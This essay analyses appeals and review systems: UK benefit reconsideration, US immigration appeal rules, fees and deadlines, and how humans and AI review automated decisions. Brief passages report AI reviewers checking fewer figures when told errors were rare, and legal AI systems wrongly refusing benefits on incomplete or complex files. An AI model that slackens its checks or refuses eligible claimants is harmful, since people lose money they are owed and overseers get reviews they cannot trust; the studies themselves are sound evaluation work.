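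There may also be many errors in the other direction. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) cites reporting by the newspaper NRC that the ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. At the minimum award of €30,000, that would come to €600 million. Palmen rejects the claim as inaccurate and incomplete. Part of the dispute is about the tax authority's records of letters it sent to parents. Palmen says these records can't show whether or how the parents replied. Settling the question would mean repeating every assessment, and Palmen has refused to put families through that again.

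These errors are a reason to test a correction on a random sample before applying it to everyone, and to let people appeal against the new decision. If the corrected program calculates that someone is owed money, the agency can pay automatically and accept a few overpayments. But an official should check the file and hear from the person before the agency demands money, because automatic demands caused the harm in Australia.

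## What happens when review is cut to fit capacity

Correcting shared faults reduces appeals in the long run, but an institution with a large backlog usually wants relief sooner. It can require an internal review before any appeal, abolish some rights of appeal, charge fees, shorten deadlines, stop giving reasons, set quotas for its reviewers or dismiss most appeals by default. All of these can reduce the work, but whether wrong decisions still get corrected depends on who stops appealing and how carefully reviewers examine the remaining appeals.

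In the original system above, people brought 20,000 appeals against wrong refusals and 18,000 against correct ones. A barrier that stopped half of each group would leave 19,000 appeals and lose 10,000 corrections. A barrier that stopped only the appeals against correct refusals would leave 20,000 appeals and lose no corrections. Caseload statistics would look almost the same in both cases.

### Mandatory Reconsideration

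Since October 2013, claimants have had to go through an internal review by the Department for Work and Pensions before appealing most British benefit decisions. The backlog across all the UK's tribunals for disputes with the state then fell from 313,000 cases in 2013 to 140,000 in 2014. Rizzotti and Tomlinson attribute most of the decline to reforms in social security and immigration.

Their figures for the disability benefit PIP show where claimants now leave the process. The last three rows are estimates calculated from the rates above them.

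| | 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 854,194 | 929,811 |
| Initial decisions that refuse PIP | 50.3% | 57.1% |
| Reconsideration requests, as a share of initial decisions | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Reconsiderations that leave the decision unchanged | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| Unchanged decisions that claimants appeal | 52.2% | 43.7% |
| Appeals | 94,745 | 86,820 |
| Reconsiderations completed | about 274,000 | about 267,000 |
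| DWP changes the decision | about 92,000 | about 68,000 |
| DWP leaves it unchanged and the claimant stops | about 87,000 | about 112,000 |

Some of these claimants had received an award and wanted a higher one. The rates are also approximate, because they compare events in the same year instead of following individual claims.

If everyone who asked for reconsideration had gone straight to the tribunal, it would have received about three times as many appeals. Rizzotti and Tomlinson treat this as an upper bound because some people who are willing to write to DWP would never start a tribunal case. In 2025–26, the difference would have been about 180,000 appeals. Reconsideration prevented about 68,000 of these by changing the decision, while the other 112,000 claimants gave up. The two groups were almost the same size in 2019–20, but reconsideration now reduces the tribunal's caseload mainly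 because people drop out.

Claimants have also become less likely to ask for reconsideration. If they had requested it and then appealed at the 2019–20 rates, the tribunal would have received about 134,000 PIP appeals in 2025–26 instead of 87,000. The social security backlog grew by about 50,000 in the year to June 2026, and the extra appeals would have nearly doubled that increase.

The data can't show whether the 112,000 people who gave up had weak cases, because only appealed cases get a tribunal result. If 10% of them would have won, the stage cost about 11,000 people money they were entitled to. If they would have won as often as the people who did appeal, it cost about 73,000 people money they were entitled to.

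Appellants' success rate has fallen since 2019–20, whereas it should have risen if mainly weak cases were dropping out. This is some evidence that reconsideration is not getting better at filtering out weak cases. It isn't conclusive, because better initial decisions would also lower the success rate. DWP could check by asking tribunal members to decide the cases of a random sample of 1,000 people who stopped after reconsideration. This would estimate the share who would have won to within about 3 percentage points.

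Internal review can still be worthwhile. The 68,000 people whose decisions DWP changed avoided a tribunal wait of many months, and the share of changed awards rose sharply in 2019, when staff began contacting claimants for more evidence. When reviewers only reread the file, they correct far fewer decisions, and the review adds a step at which people can give up.

### Abolishing rights of appeal

The UK's Immigration Act 2014 removed several rights of appeal against Home Office decisions, including most of those on work and study visas, and left mainly appeals about protection, human rights and European free movement. Many people who lost their right of appeal can instead request an "administrative review", in which another Home Office official checks for casework errors. In the scheme's early years, reviewers changed fewer than one in ten of the decisions they checked for people already in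 the country, a much lower share than tribunals had changed on appeal. The types of case were not identical, but the Home Office's decisions are unlikely to have improved that much just as appeals ended.

A person can still ask for judicial review, but the judge considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Someone refused a visa may also recast the dispute as a human rights claim to get back to the tribunal.

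Reviewers' hours may fall by less than the number of appeals. If 40 of every 100 appeals are simple and take two hours each, and the other 60 take four, abolishing the simple appeals would reduce the caseload by 40% but the hours of work by only 25%. The remaining appeals would take longer on average, which may partly explain the fall in the immigration tribunal's disposals per sitting day.

A government can also keep the appeal but reduce what the reviewer may do. In its 2026 proposals for special educational needs, the Department for Education would change the remedies that the tribunal can order and try to settle more disputes before they reach it.

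### Fees

The clearest evidence on fees comes from Britain's employment tribunals. From July 2013, a worker had to pay £390 or £1,200, depending on the type of claim, to take a case to a hearing. Claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed down. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), ruling that they prevented access to justice.

The Court noted that successful claims became a smaller share of the total after the fees were introduced. That share should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred people with weak claims. Someone owed £300 in wages has little reason to risk £390 in fees, even with a strong case, so the fees deterred small claims as well as weak ones. Poorer claimants could apply for a reduction, but the Court found that many people who didn't qualify could not realistically afford to pay.

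A much larger fee seems to have made little difference to the number of appeals at the US Board of Immigration Appeals. In 2025 Congress raised the fee for an appeal from $110 to at least $900, and by March 2026 it was $1,030. *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), a rule from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts and the Board, reports that the increase has not appreciably affected the number of appeals. The Board can waive the fee, and people facing deportation have far more to lose (B) than $1,030 (C), so the increase makes little difference to whether they meet the condition for appealing, q × B > C.

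### Short deadlines

An institution can shorten its appeal deadline without spending anything, and doing so can greatly reduce the number of appeals. A short deadline favours people who already have a lawyer or who understood the decision when they received it, whether or not their case is strong. In Britain, detained asylum seekers once had two working days to appeal, with a hearing a few days later. In 2015 the High Court quashed the rules that set this timetable because it was so tight that the system itself was unfair, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

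The US government defends a ten-day appeal deadline by arguing that people have been able to file electronically, at any hour, since 2021. This addresses slow mail, but most people in removal proceedings have no lawyer, and those in detention may have little access to a computer. In ten days they have to find help, raise the fee or request a waiver, and identify every mistake the judge made. They often have to do this without a written decision, because immigration judges can rule orally.

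The agency acknowledges that its rule will make it harder for some people to get a lawyer. It responds that they could have looked for one earlier, and that someone whose appeal the Board dismisses can still have up to 55 days in total to find a lawyer for the federal courts (10 to appeal, 15 for the dismissal and 30 to file in court). But the rule also treats any issue missing from the notice of appeal as waived, so a lawyer who takes the case after the notice is filed may be unable to raise the best argument.

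### Output quotas

From October 2018 until 2021, the Justice Department expected each immigration judge to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of decisions remanded. At about 250 working days a year, that is nearly three cases a day. The Social Security Administration has asked its judges to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year.

A quota can get more work from a judge who is needlessly slow, but a judge who is already working hard can meet it only by spending less time on each case, and will tend to choose the quickest outcome. Social Security judges argued in a lawsuit they lost in 2015 that their quota pushed them towards approving claims, because an award takes less time to write than a refusal. In immigration courts, the quickest course is often to refuse someone more time to find a lawyer or evidence. The same kind of quota could therefore cause wrong approvals in one system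 and wrong refusals in the other. No published data isolate the effect of either quota on accuracy.

### Decisions without reasons

The Board of Immigration Appeals received fewer than 3,000 appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998. In 1999 the Justice Department limited the use of three-member panels and allowed a single member to affirm some decisions without writing an opinion. The Executive Office for Immigration Review credits this "streamlining" with a 50% rise in productivity in fiscal 2001.

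In 2002 the department went further and required a single member to affirm without an opinion in certain cases, such as when the result was correct and precedent settled the issues. It also cut the number of authorised members from 23 to 11.

The Board initially decided more cases, but petitions to the federal courts of appeals against its decisions rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2001 to about 12,000 in 2005. The increase in Board decisions explains only part of this rise, because the share of decisions that people challenged in court also grew, from roughly 5% to roughly 25%. A person who gets a one-line affirmance can't tell whether anyone considered their argument, and their lawyer has no reasoning to point to when advising them to stop. Some people also went to court to gain time, which the slower Board had previously given them.

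The evidence on whether outcomes were correct is less complete, but it is unfavourable. *Refugee Roulette*, the study of differences between asylum judges, found that the Board ruled for asylum applicants in a much smaller share of appeals after the 2002 changes. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago said it had reversed the Board, at least in part, in 40% of the 136 petitions it had decided on the merits over the previous year, compared with 18% of other civil cases against the government. This was one court and a fairly small number of cases, but its judges plainly thought the Board was missing serious errors.

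Appeals also took longer than the Board's statistics suggested. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2012 that the Executive Office reported averages of 54 days for appeals reviewed by one member and 76 days for those reviewed by three. From start to finish, these appeals took an average of 372 and 361 days, respectively.

### Dismissal by default

The Board's backlog grew from 37,285 appeals at the end of fiscal 2015 to 202,946 ten years later. In April 2025 the department cut the Board's authorised size from 28 members to 15. About 400 appeals arrive each working day, or nearly 100,000 a year, which is more than 6,600 for each member. Staff attorneys prepare the cases, but if the members did all the work themselves, they would have about 18 minutes per appeal.

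The rule of February 2026 proposed to stop deciding most of these appeals. It had three main parts:

- A person would have 10 days to appeal instead of 30, except in most cases where a judge had considered and refused asylum on its merits.
- The Board would ignore any issue that the notice of appeal did not raise.
- A single member would dismiss the appeal within 15 days unless a majority of all the permanent members voted, within 10 days of filing, to hear it.

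If the Board didn't vote in time, the appeal would fail automatically. The immigration judge's decision would then stand as the one a federal court could review.

With all 15 posts filled, an appellant would need eight votes. Ten calendar days include five to eight working days, so 2,000 to 3,200 appeals would be awaiting a possible vote at any time. For each appeal, a clerk would have to register it and check the fee, an attorney would have to read the file and advise a member, and that member would have to persuade colleagues to take it. They would do this without a hearing transcript, because the Board would order one only after accepting the appeal. More than 60 former immigration judges and Board members told the court that any substantive review would be "simply impossible".

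The Executive Office said the Board would consider the entire record before deciding whether to dismiss an appeal. That is hard to reconcile with the rule, which required a single member to dismiss the appeal "without further consideration" unless the member referred it to the full Board.

### The Amica ruling and the November rule

Five non-profit organisations that help immigrants sued in February 2026. The US District Court for the District of Columbia struck down all three parts of the rule on 8 March, the day before it was to take effect. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, and the department had not done so.

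The government relied on two exceptions. The court held that the first, for rules about an agency's internal procedure, didn't apply because the new system would decide the outcome of most appeals before they began. The court also rejected the second, for foreign affairs, which the government had invoked by arguing that the rule would help its work with other countries on illegal immigration.

The court ruled narrowly, without deciding whether default dismissal breaks immigration law or whether the department had justified it adequately. It also left some lesser changes in force, such as requiring both sides to file their written arguments at the same time, because the organisations had not shown that these would cause irreparable harm.

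The department therefore had a straightforward remedy. It collected comments until April, responded to 1,615 of them, and issued a final rule on 17 November (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). All three parts return for decisions made from 17 December 2026 (Lerner, *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*, 2026).

On 23 November the Board made the deadline stricter still, holding in *Matter of Gomez Pacheco* that it has no power to extend it and overruling its own precedent that allowed extensions for good reason. Someone who spends those ten days in hospital will now lose the chance to appeal, and normally the chance to go to court. EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) summarises a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noting that the department had said exceptional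 extensions would be possible and predicting new lawsuits under the Constitution and immigration law. Those cases would have to deal with the questions that the March ruling left open.

### Could the Board have kept up?

The government's best argument for quick dismissal is that it would reduce delay. The Board completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal 2026, its highest total in 20 years, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments* (2026). At that pace, the 202,946 appeals pending when the year began would take more than four years to clear even if no new ones arrived. People with strong cases may spend those years unable to work securely or bring over family, while people with weak cases gain time in the country. Longer waits therefore attract weak appeals, which lengthen the waits further. Quick dismissal would break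 that cycle and let people with good arguments reach an independent court within weeks.

The government also argues that more staff would not have solved the problem. The Board gained 13 authorised members after 2015, but it exceeded its 2015 case completions in only three of the years up to April 2025. After the cuts its output rose, from 8,405 completed cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 with 28 members to 11,473 in the fourth with between 16 and 19, including temporary members. The Executive Office blames earlier managers for the backlog and says even better management and more resources would not be enough now.

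But going by the same figures, a larger Board looks more useful than the government suggests. At the fourth quarter's pace, each member would complete about 2,400 to 2,900 cases a year, so 35 to 41 members could keep up with 100,000 new appeals a year. Another 14 to 17 could clear the backlog in five years. A larger Board would need more staff attorneys, and the fourth quarter's faster pace may have made decisions worse. Still, the Executive Office hired more than 300 permanent immigration judges in fiscal 2026, and the immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases. If the department can expand the immigration courts that much, it could probably also afford a Board of 50 or 60 members.

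The government also argues that full review rarely changes anything. Between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, the Board upheld an appeal on the merits in only 123 of 55,065 cases, or about one in 450. That count leaves out remands. Some remands are routine, such as sending a case back to update a background check, but others are ordered because the judge made a mistake, and the person may then win. Without a breakdown of the remands, nobody can tell how many wrong decisions the Board was correcting.

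### Where the work goes

Critics of the rule expect much of the work to move to the federal courts, as it did after 2002. Suppose an agency saves s on each appeal by cutting its review, the share of people who go to court rises by Δ, and each court case costs the public k. The cut saves money overall only if

$$s > \Delta \times k$$

After 2002 the share rose by about 20 percentage points. With a similar rise, the new rule would save public money only if a court case costs less than five times as much as the Board's review. A federal appeal usually involves three judges, their clerks and a government lawyer, so it could easily cost more than that. The saving would appear in the Justice Department's figures for the Board, while the courts would bear much of the cost.

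The Executive Office doesn't expect a significant increase in petitions. It reasons that people who would have lost at the Board would have gone to court anyway, and that decisions in a person's favour can't produce a petition. But if the rule leads the Board to dismiss an appeal it would previously have allowed, that person now has a reason to go to court.

The Executive Office accepts that faster decisions will also lead people to petition sooner. Even if the same share of people petition, disposing of 100,000 new appeals a year, instead of 46,400 old and new ones, could roughly double the number of petitions. The Independent reported that the courts are already strained by a separate wave of lawsuits over immigration detention.

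The more serious objection is that courts can't replace the Board even if they have time. They must accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless any reasonable person would have to disagree, and for some forms of relief they can't review the facts at all. If a judge misunderstood a witness, the Board may be the only body that could correct the mistake. Going to court also doesn't automatically stop a deportation, although an appeal to the Board generally does. The person has to ask the court for a stay, and may be deported before winning the case.

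Default dismissal would also leave more differences between judges uncorrected, because the Board would decide fewer appeals on the merits. An asylum applicant's chances already depend heavily on which judge hears the case. With fewer reversals to learn from, the Board would be less able to notice when many judges were making the same mistake.

The government can fairly answer that a review four years late is also a poor safeguard. A preliminary check would help only if someone had time to read the file and the power to send a doubtful case forward. Under this rule, the check takes place within a few working days, and a majority of the Board's busy members must agree before the appeal can continue.

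### Replacing the asylum tribunal

Britain is considering a different way to get through its asylum appeals. The government's 2026 proposals would abolish the immigration tribunal in its current form and bring back independent adjudicators, who heard immigration appeals until a 2005 reform replaced them with a tribunal of immigration judges.

The government hopes that a new body will decide cases faster. Unlike default dismissal, the plan would still give appellants a decision from someone outside the Home Office, so it would not necessarily correct fewer errors. That will depend on whether adjudicators have enough time and experience to test the evidence.

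The changeover could make the backlog worse. The existing tribunal finishes about 17,000 cases a quarter. If judges left early and new adjudicators took time to learn the work, a 20% drop in output for one year would add about 13,600 cases to the backlog. Inexperienced adjudicators might also make more legal mistakes, which would lead to more appeals to the Upper Tribunal or its replacement.

Adjudicators' independence will depend largely on who appoints them and who can remove them. Members of the US Board of Immigration Appeals exercise their own judgement under the regulations, but they serve at the discretion of the attorney general, whose department abolished nearly half of their posts in 2025.

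## Who should review an automated decision: people, AI systems or both

Lawyers who oppose Britain's plan for new asylum adjudicators expect more errors and delays if non-judges hear appeals (So, 2026, *Lawyers slam UK government's pitch to establish a non-judge body*). They object on grounds of training and independence. Anyone who reviews an automated decision needs both, and must also be able to find out what the software did.

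Suppose a program refuses a disability claim because it misread a scanned medical report. To correct the error, the reviewer needs the scan, the data the program extracted from it, a stated reason specific enough to check, time to compare them, and authority to replace the decision. If the agency supplies only the extracted data, the refusal will look correct even to a careful reviewer.

Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record, covering the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system an agency uses. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their software to a set standard. A reviewer could learn from a dossier that one version often misread handwriting. But a good audit result is weak evidence that any one person's claim was decided correctly, so the reviewer would still need that person's file.

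A reviewer's authority can exist only on paper. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool for deciding benefit eligibility. According to a public register, the caseworker has the final say, but caseworkers may feel they have to accept a result that they or their managers regard as neutral. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, most busy people will agree.

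### Enough to ask for a review, or enough to win one

The affected person needs less information than the reviewer does. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a "triggering standard", met by information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, from an "overturn standard", met by information sufficient to change the decision. They ask only that people get enough information to trigger a review. This makes sense if the reviewer can then see more than the applicant could. If both get the same two-line explanation, the reviewer can't judge the decision much better than the applicant could.

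Many proposals rely on counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". These help someone plan a new application, but they are much less useful for contesting the original decision. The example treats the recorded income as correct, so an applicant may never notice if the bank got it wrong.

Counterfactuals can expose discrimination, for instance by showing that an applicant would have got an interview if he had been white. But an employer has little reason to disclose such a result, and changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With k protected characteristics there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to change, which is 3 for two and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote suggest letting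 people test a limited number of changes that they choose.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic about the common explanation methods. They prove that these methods can show at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would approve someone almost identical to a rejected applicant. If the two deserve the same answer, one decision is wrong, but the mistake could be the approval.

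They identify three kinds of evidence that justify reversing a decision. One is a wrong fact about the person, if the correct fact would change the result. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as dated drafts from a student whom software has flagged for cheating.

The last is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, so a developer could easily have ended up with a different model that was just as accurate overall. Suppose the developer trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. Unless the agency has grounds to think its own model is better than the rest, there is at least a 30% chance that its decision is wrong. That is a good reason for someone to read the file, although it doesn't settle the case.

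### How often people follow a wrong recommendation

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Recent experiments support this, because their results differ widely.

The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial designed with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When a debt collector sues and the defendant doesn't respond, court staff check over a dozen legal requirements before a judge orders payment. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review such files with or without an AI assistant. The assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and linked to the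 passage it relied on. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

The assistant raised average accuracy per requirement from about 88% to 94% and cut review time by 26%. Students accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. But much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to reject the case. Students with the assistant caught nine of these and students without it caught eight, so the trial is too small to show whether the tool helps with the worst errors.

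*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The law students did much better. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the students had a checklist and a source for every recommendation. Explanations alone may not help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which an explanation made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

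How long reviewers spend on each case may matter more than whether they use AI. The Los Angeles court's staff spend about four minutes on a case. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests and found six with defects that should have stopped the judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked. Even without AI, the students caught most of the serious defects when they had a checklist and ten minutes, though they knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

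Similarly, research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) found that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones. Granting is easiest for a hurried examiner, whereas a hurried appeals officer will usually find it easiest to leave the original decision in place.

Reviewers may also check less when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in drafts against company accounts. In one experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, but when the researchers told the model that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. In another, it caught 32% of the wrong figures with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It missed errors because it didn't look, and it corrected the figure every time it found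 the relevant line.

People may behave differently, but the problem is plausible for them too. If software is wrong in 1% of cases, an official who checks 20 cases a day will see about one error a week. An agency can plant known errors among the real cases to give reviewers a reason to keep looking and to measure how many errors they catch.

Older research shows that people also ignore good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, reports that participants in a 2019 laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In a study with real judges, they followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Kentucky judges followed a similar tool at first and then drifted back to their old habits. Pride may be one reason, since workers in *Barriers to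 AI Adoption* (2025) relied on AI advice less when others could see them doing so.

A higher override rate therefore doesn't show that review is better. Suppose software gets 95% of yes-or-no cases right and a reviewer reverses 10% of its decisions at random. On average, the reviewer will fix 0.5 errors per 100 cases and create 9.5 new ones, so accuracy will fall to 86%. An agency has to measure separately how often its reviewers reverse wrong decisions and how often they reverse right ones.

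### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The rules then make a faulty system look safe. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have to defend, and blame the official who signed the decision when something goes wrong. Michigan, for example, could have met a simple oversight rule by having staff sign each fraud finding its computer produced.

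Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the project went ahead.

Human oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool display wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites this finding and a contrary one, in which people monitoring an algorithm intervened less on its least accurate recommendations. The Allegheny staff had spoken to the callers and so knew things that the score left out, an advantage that reviewers lack if they see only the software's inputs.

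*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that this debate concentrates on the official who uses the system and pays too little attention to the person the decision affects. In an appeal, that person tells the reviewer where to look, for instance by saying that she never worked for the employer named in the letter. Much of the evidence on oversight instead concerns people who monitor a stream of mostly correct recommendations. Appealed decisions are also more likely to be wrong. In the original system described earlier, 10% of refusals were wrong, but 53% of appealed refusals were. Green's argument is therefore stronger against routine sign-off than against appeals, as long as the reviewer has time to consider what the appellant says.

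His proposal also has a drawback if it returns more decisions to officials who are already overworked. The support officials receive can affect what they decide. An analysis of more than 1.5 million removal proceedings and 32,000 personnel records found that giving a US immigration judge one law clerk reduced the likelihood of removal by 5.2 percentage points, or about 26 fewer removals in 500 cases, and raised the likelihood of asylum by 4.4 points. These effects were larger than those of the judge's previous job or the president who appointed them.

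Overloaded judges may shorten hearings or rely on assumptions about the people in front of them, and the resulting mistakes seem to affect mostly immigrants. The analysis measured outcomes, not accuracy, so some of the 26 removals could have been correct. It also can't show that research software would have the same effect as clerks, since a clerk can tell the judge that a draft ruling is wrong.

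### Summaries and error flags

The British Home Office now uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, describes the tool as built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All asylum caseworkers have had this tool since April 2026, and they have had a second tool, which searches country policy, since July 2025.

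In the pilot, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that staff later checked 203 summaries from live use and failed 45 of them, or 22%. If the 203 were a random sample, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the difference, but stricter marking could. Open Rights Group calculates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

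Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI wrote it. If a summary leaves out an arrest, the refusal letter may simply say that the applicant faces no risk. On appeal, a judge can notice the missing arrest from the full transcript, but not from the same summary. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, reports a similar near miss. An AI summary of a care assessment said something completely different from the original, and a social worker noticed only because she read it.

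Some tribunal judges use summaries too. In a 2025 tax case, *VP Evans v HMRC*, a First-tier Tribunal judge disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents and said he had checked the summaries and made the decision himself. The disclosure at least lets the losing side look for mistakes in the summaries.

Sorting cases by likely error carries less risk, because a case with an error the software misses is no worse off than before, as long as some unflagged cases still get checked. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food aid, assuming that 80% of the AI's flags were real errors. In the simulation, adding ordinary review helped more than perfecting the software. When the software detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions met the error-reduction target by checking only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also using ordinary review.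 When the software detected every error it could in principle see, the numbers were 21 and 27.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has for years used software to flag possible problems in disability appeals. Its Insight program reads the text of decisions and warns hearing and appeals staff before a case moves on, according to the SSA's AI inventory (2024). It can flag more than 30 types of error, as Ho, Marcus and Ray noted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal funding for other tools that will flag weaknesses in the reasoning of disability decisions. With all of these tools, an official still decides what to do about a warning.

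Agencies may be tempted to cut staff once they have such tools. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* warns the SSA against doing so before it has safeguards in place. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that Department of Veterans Affairs officials promise AI won't replace their claims processors, but that a member of Congress said some of those employees had reported incorrect information from the technology.

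### Could AI decide an appeal?

The strongest current models do well on legal tests. *JusticeAxis* (October 2026) tests whether models can apply legal rules without being too rigid or inventing grounds of their own. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which both already have successors, averaged 91% and 79% across four measures of correctness. They scored lowest on sentencing, at 85% and 68%, and erred more often by being too rigid than too free. An appeals body would need to watch for this rigidity, since many appellants ask for an exception.

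*NitiBench+* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on questions about Thai law in 17 fields. Those two scored roughly 7 to 8.5 points in every field, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored between 4 and 5.3. An agency that buys a cheap model to handle a large caseload can't assume it will perform as well as the best ones.

Real appeal files often lack facts that are usually supplied when AI systems are tested on legal questions. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. They left a legally required fact out of 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was to ask for more information. Four AI systems from late 2025 answered 84–90% of the complete questions correctly but an average of only 15% of the incomplete ones.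 One system refused benefits outright in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

Telling the models to hold back when facts were missing made them more cautious even when the file was complete. GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. Afane and colleagues did better by splitting the work into steps. The system first listed every fact the law required, then looked for each one in the file, and reviewed its own findings before deciding. This scored 89% on both kinds of case. Newer models have replaced the ones in the test, so the 15% figure is no guide to how current systems would perform. But the test is worth repeating on any system an agency plans to use, because tests that use only complete files can't reveal this weakness.

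Accuracy can also change without warning. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on eligibility rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong in one set, each time rejecting someone who qualified. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times. By April, most of the failures had disappeared, though the model's name had not changed.

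Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells an alternative, in which AI turns the law into formal rules and a conventional program applies them. Experts can read and test the rules before anyone's claim depends on them. But a mistake in a rule would still affect every decision that uses it.

### Appeals on large platforms

Online platforms already handle more appeals than any tribunal could. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaints systems in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. At one minute per complaint, human review would have taken 2.75 million hours.

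The Act doesn't let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone, but a minute or less of human attention may not be a meaningful review. The 30% reversal rate can't show whether it is, for the same reasons that other reversal rates are poor measures of accuracy. Platforms would need to publish how long people spend on complaints and how often they disagree with the software.

Very few disputes reach the independent bodies that the Act created. Agence Europe reports that these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. If internal complaints arrived evenly over the two years, the bodies examined about one dispute for every 23,000 internal complaints. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 fell within its remit. It issued about 1,500 decisions, according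 to The Sun Malaysia.

These bodies often lack the case records they need. In a Tech Policy Press article, the Centre complains that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply what it needs to review most account suspensions. YouTube, which the Centre has criticised for poor cooperation, replied that the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for users' data. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, also see platforms' limited participation and information-sharing as the main constraints. Some of them work for another dispute body and so have an interest in this conclusion, but no reviewer can judge a suspension without knowing why the platform imposed it.

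### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer could read every decision, including the ones nobody appeals. How much this helps depends on what share of the first system's errors the reviewer misses. If the first system is wrong in 5% of cases and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of decisions are still wrong after review. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first system and misses 80% of the errors, 4% of decisions are still wrong.

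The reviewer will also reverse some correct decisions. If e is the first system's error rate, m the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, the final error rate is

$$e \times m + (1 - e) \times w$$

The table applies this to a million decisions.

| Reviewer | Original errors left | Total errors if it also reverses 1% of correct decisions |
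|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Misses 10% of errors | 5,000 | 14,500 |
| Misses 80% of errors | 40,000 | 49,500 |

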